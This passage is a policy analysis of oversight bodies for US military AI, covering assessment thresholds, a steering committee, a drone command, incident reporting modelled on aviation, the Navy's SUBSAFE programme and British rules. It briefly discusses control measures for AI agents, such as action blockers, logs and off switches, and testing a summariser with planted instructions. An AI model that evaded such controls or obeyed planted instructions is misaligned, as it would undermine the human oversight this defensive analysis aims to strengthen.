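A user count is easy to verify and saves assessors from reviewing many small tools. The department had 378 reported uses of AI in February 2026, according to GAO. But the number of users is a poor measure of how much harm a system could do. The test would cover a program that 600 clerks use to sort invoices, if it were connected to an important enough database, but not a program that 40 officers use to propose 1,000 targets a day. Maven had more than 20,000 users by 2025 and should qualify. An agent that one command builds on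 top of Maven for its own targeting staff might not, if the department counts it as a separate system.

Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to ask how the department will assess the systems left out, and perhaps to require standards for them. The team could also assess these systems on its own initiative. The threshold limits only what the department must assess by 2028, and Section 1533 does not prevent it from starting with the 40 officers' program.

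### A steering committee and a new command

Section 1535 of the same act created a nominally more senior body, the AI Futures Steering Committee. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it, and its members also include the deputy heads of the military services, according to DefenseScoop (2025). The committee must forecast the development of advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work), study what rivals might do with it, and write a policy for adopting such systems and limiting their risks. Its report to Congress is due on January 31, 2027, and the committee ends that December.

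These officials could stop almost any system in the department, but they have little time to study one. The law requires only a meeting every three months and provides no staff or budget. Basumallik and colleagues expect that busy members may delegate the work to subordinates, who would draft an acceptable report and put off the hard disagreements. The co-chairs would also judge procedures they run themselves, since the vice chairman helps review autonomous weapons and the deputy secretary can waive that review.

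The department should have set up the committee by April 1, 2026. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign of it by June 30, and none seems to have appeared since, though the law doesn't require an announcement. Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth in March for a briefing on the plans. Such attention from Congress may determine whether the committee does more than write a report.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would be a much larger institution, with a four-star commander. Hegseth announced it on September 30, 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, but so far only the planning team exists. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of November 30 that sets two deadlines. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by January 7, and the command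 is to begin operating by October 1, 2027.

It isn't clear how much of this requires Congress to act. Vincent writes that a new combatant command requires statutory authorisation. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress, though the commander would need Senate confirmation and the special budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. The memo states that the secretary can delegate the powers he already has. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee has signalled doubts.

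This command would itself use AI, and its mission would be to build and supply uncrewed systems quickly. It could still help contain risks, because a single headquarters could train all operators to one standard, keep one set of failure records and track which drones run which software. It could not independently judge whether its own drones are ready, yet the Senate's version of the command would have authority over operational testing. This would not be unusual, since the services already test their own equipment, but it would depend on close supervision by the Pentagon's test office, which has lost much of its staff.

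### What Congress may add in fiscal 2027

The House and Senate drafts of the next defence authorisation act would mostly give new duties to existing bodies. The House bill would establish a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk. The programme would track and fix problems at every stage from development to operation. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's text includes a similar repository, which would also cover near misses and unintended behaviour.

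The Senate text would also write the senior review of autonomous weapons into law. Operators would need a way to intervene in or end an engagement, and systems would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The operational test office would check that the systems work against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon, however, proposed cutting that office's funding by two thirds in the same year's budget request.

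Moving the review from a directive into a statute would stop the Barrier Removal Board from waiving it and a secretary from rewriting it without Congress. The protection would be weaker if the directive's own waiver survived, and it is unclear from the Senate draft whether it would.

The Senate text would prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Leaders already have strong reasons to keep that decision for themselves, so they would give up little under the ban, and it might restrain a later government that feared a surprise attack. It would not cover software that shapes the warning a president receives. It also would not cover the choice of nuclear targets, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand addresses.

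None of this is law yet. A Senate vote to begin debate failed on July 14, and the House passed its bill on July 22 by 219 votes to 206. After the November elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain because of disputes over total defence spending and Iran. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine expected the bill and defence spending to be settled together. No final version appears to have passed by early December. If Congress doesn't finish before its term ends on January 3, both bills lapse and the new Congress, with Democrats in control of both chambers, would have to start again.

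### Incident reporting and secrecy

Aviation has half a century of experience with incident reporting. On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an approach clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines.

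The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The next year, NASA, which can't punish pilots, began receiving the reports instead. Its analysts read each one, sometimes call the sender for details, and then remove names and other identifying facts. They send alerts about urgent hazards and put many of the reports in a public database. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

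NASA has independence, access and skill. It has no power to stop a flight, and pilots talk to it for that reason. The FAA has that power and acts on what NASA learns. One body therefore doesn't need all four properties, as long as another body has the power to act and a reason to use what the first one learns.

A military could copy the separation, but secrecy makes patterns harder to notice. Suppose ten secret programmes each use the same model 2,000 times a year, and a fault appears once in 10,000 uses. Each programme would average 0.2 cases a year, and the chance that the fault appears at least twice in any one of them that year is about 16%. An office that received reports from all ten would average two cases a year and have a 59% chance of seeing at least two, which may be enough for it to suspect a common cause.

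Need-to-know rules hinder such an office, because staff in one programme may not be allowed to know that another exists. The company that could repair the model may have few cleared employees, and publishing a fault could show an enemy how to exploit it. Even inside one organisation, a report may never reach the people who need it, as reportedly happened with the 2019 observation about Minab.

Splitting each report in two would help. One part would describe the model, the task and the type of failure, with as little secret detail as possible, and the other would stay inside the programme. For example, the first part could state that "the summariser omits source warnings in reports of more than 40 pages" without revealing anything about any source. Splitting doesn't work when the failure pattern is itself secret, such as a paint scheme that hides a tank from a recognition model. A few cleared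 people would have to read those reports in full, and their files would list the military's AI weaknesses, making them a prime target for foreign spies.

An AI reporting programme would have to collect logs and check samples of routine decisions as well as take voluntary reports, because a wrong target can look exactly like a right one. Voluntary reports also can't give a failure rate, since nobody knows how many failures go unreported.

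### What the US Navy did after losing the Thresher

SUBSAFE, the Navy's programme to ensure that submarines keep water out and can surface in an emergency, is the strongest American precedent for an overseer with the power to halt work. The Navy created it after the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep-diving trial off New England on April 10, 1963, killing 129 people. A naval court of inquiry concluded that a pipe had probably failed in the engine room and sprayed seawater on electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. The crew tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air probably froze and blocked the flow. Bruce Rule, an acoustic analyst who studied recordings of the sinking, has argued that an electrical failure came first.

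Before the trial, the shipyard used ultrasound to test 145 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints and found that about 14% were below standard. At that rate, the whole boat would have had about 420 bad joints. The yard didn't test the rest before the submarine went to sea.

The Navy started SUBSAFE that December. The Navy redesigned the emergency ballast system and drew a boundary around every part that keeps out the sea or helps the submarine surface. Each of these parts needs "objective quality evidence", meaning a record that someone else can verify, such as a pressure test or an analysis of the metal. Without the record, a part is unacceptable even if perfectly made. Anyone who opens the boundary for a repair has to document and retest whatever they disturbed before the submarine's certificate is valid. A submarine without a certificate can't dive to its full depth.

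Nancy Leveson, who helped run the 1986 programming experiment described earlier, explains how the Navy divides authority in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). A programme manager controls the budget and schedule but may choose only among designs that a separate technical authority has found acceptable. A third office audits the work. The technical authority and the auditors are independent of the people under pressure to deliver a submarine, but they are still part of the Navy.

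The Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost only USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men and did not have full SUBSAFE certification. In 2005, the certified USS San Francisco struck an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the submarine surfaced and returned to port.

This comparison makes the programme look somewhat better than it was, because many of the 16 were primitive boats. A fairer count starts at the end of the Second World War. The Navy lost three submarines at sea in the 18 years up to and including the Thresher, and one in the 63 years since. If the yearly risk had stayed the same, the chance that at least three of the four losses would fall in those first 18 years is about 4%. Even this figure slightly overstates the evidence for an improvement, because the first period is defined to end with a disaster.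 The other two losses in that period followed a battery explosion and a collision, which SUBSAFE does not aim to prevent. The programme very probably saved lives, but the count of sinkings can't show how many.

A certificate also covers only the risks it was written to address. In 2012, for example, a shipyard worker set fire to the submarine USS Miami, and the Navy scrapped it.

SUBSAFE's method suits submarine hulls better than most AI. A valve has a known job, and engineers can calculate the pressure on it at any depth. It changes between inspections only through wear and repairs, which the Navy tracks. Unlike seawater, an enemy deliberately looks for weaknesses, such as inputs that fool a model. An AI agent that stores what it has seen changes as it runs, which is the equivalent of repeatedly opening the SUBSAFE boundary without reporting it.

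The Navy has a similar certification for the computerised systems that steer its newer submarines, so software can be certified this way. But that software changes only when engineers change it. The equivalent for an agent would be a certified boundary made of the fixed parts around the model, including the program that blocks forbidden actions, the log and the off switch. The rule on missing evidence applies to agents almost unchanged. Under that rule, the lack of a file alone would have made the agent in the reported Accenture incident unacceptable from the first day.

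### The British case for extension

Britain added its military AI rules to existing arrangements. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, known as JSP 936, was published in November 2024 and applies throughout defence. It requires each main part of the organisation to have a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams assess ethical risks alongside safety and legal ones, and refer the most serious cases to senior officials or ministers. The people already responsible for the safety of a ship or aircraft are also responsible for the AI in it, and must cover that AI in their safety case.

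The main argument for extending existing institutions is that a failure of the AI in an aircraft is a failure of the aircraft. A separate AI regulator might understand the model without knowing what happens when the model gives a wrong altitude near the ground. Two regulators might also each assume that the other had checked the connection between model and aircraft, as in Kapusta and colleagues' example of a robot that two offices approve. Extending an existing regulator's role avoids that gap and a second approval queue.

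Relying on existing regulators works less well for the hypothetical summariser, which only advises a headquarters. Britain's defence safety regulators specialise in fields such as aviation, shipping and nuclear weapons, and the summariser does not clearly fall under any of them. The senior AI officer therefore has to oversee it, but works for the organisation that wants to use it.

The British arrangements also owe their strength to a new institution created earlier. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire after refuelling in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had been "a lamentable job". It rested on the assumption that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service must be safe, and it left many hazards unexamined. He also found that budget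 cuts and reorganisation had distracted the ministry from safety.

In 2010, the UK Ministry of Defence created the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying independently of the people who run it. In 2015, it became part of a new Defence Safety Authority, whose regulators can stop an unsafe activity. JSP 936 therefore extends a safety system that the ministry had rebuilt after it failed. The United States has no close equivalent that spans all its services, so an American version of JSP 936 would impose the same duties with weaker institutions to enforce them.

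### Auditors hired by the AI companies

AI companies will soon have outside auditors under an arrangement with the White House. They signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026, and the vice president that day praised working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A White House task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

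No published commitment appears to extend these audits to military use. Of the eight companies with agreements for classified networks, Google, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX are in this group, while Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection are not.

An auditor could check things that matter to the Pentagon, such as how well an AI company protects its model weights. But a company sees little of what its customers do on an isolated network, and its auditor will see no more unless the Pentagon grants access. The companies also choose and pay their auditors. Financial auditing had much the same arrangement when the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, and Congress then created a board to inspect the auditors.

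### Duplication, delay and capture

| Body | Independence from the user | Access to information | Technical skill | Power to stop a system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1533 team | Low, since its head also fields AI | Broad within the department | Depends on the staff that offices lend it | None stated |
| Steering Committee | Low | Very broad in principle | Depends on subordinates | Members have it in their other roles |
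| Autonomous Warfare Command | None, because it is the user | Full for its own systems | Probably high for drones | Over its own forces |
| Pentagon test office | High in law | Broad | High, but with fewer people | Indirect, because full production of a major weapon waits for its report |
| GAO | High | Broad but slow | Mixed | None |
| SUBSAFE offices | High within the Navy | Complete records | High | Yes |
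| British safety regulators | High within the ministry | Broad | High for vehicles and weapons, less tested for AI | Yes |
| Company auditors | Limited, since the companies pay | The company's side only | Not yet known | None known |

The usual objection to a new body is that it would duplicate existing work. Authorising officials, testers and lawyers already ask for overlapping documents. Another office reading the same file would add delay and could make everyone less careful, as probably happened at Minot. A new body is worth the delay if it produces evidence nobody else has, for instance by attacking the summariser with planted instructions each time the model changes.

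A new body can be set up quickly. SUBSAFE began eight months after the Thresher sank, and the Military Aviation Authority about five months after Haddon-Cave's report. Both followed deaths and drew on engineers already in post. The assessment team under Section 1533 has almost 18 months from the law's enactment to write its framework. Finding skilled people is harder than getting a legal mandate, and a new AI agency might recruit them from offices already short of staff. A body with a weak mandate also achieves little, as the Pentagon's council on responsible AI shows. It still had no charter after a long gap in meetings, and auditors warned that it was "at risk of lapsing again", according to Military Times.

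Capture means that an overseer comes to serve the people it oversees. Congress faced a version of this problem with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1974, Congress split the agency and gave regulation to a separate commission. The Pentagon's AI office has a similar pair of duties. Officials told GAO that its responsible AI division was supposed to test and monitor systems, but also to speed up adoption and remove regulatory barriers.

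Legal independence doesn't fully protect an overseer either. Hegseth cut the operational test office's staff and reduced its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Some of the staffing has since recovered.

A body outside the department would be harder for one secretary to shrink but would have more trouble getting access to classified information. The example of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988, suggests that outsiders can get access. Its experts inspect American nuclear weapons plants and make recommendations that the energy secretary must answer publicly. In 2018, the Energy Department issued an order that narrowed the board's access, and Congress responded by strengthening the board's legal right to information. An AI equivalent would need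 that right from the start, and it could still only make recommendations.

Extending existing institutions could close some gaps. For example, the senior officials who review autonomous weapons could also review software that proposes targets if the Defense Department widened one definition in Directive 3000.09. Incident reporting needs a new institution, because no existing office is known to both receive reports from every secret programme and lack the power to punish the people who send them.

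The hardest power to provide is the power to refuse a system that the secretary wants quickly. Congress could give this power to a technical authority inside the department but separate from the AI office, on the model of SUBSAFE. The authority would review only a short list of uses, such as proposing targets, assessing missile warnings and acting on live networks, which would keep its workload manageable. If the requirement were set by statute, the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it. But the authority's budget would still pass through the secretary, and programme managers would have a reason to describe their systems as falling outside the list.
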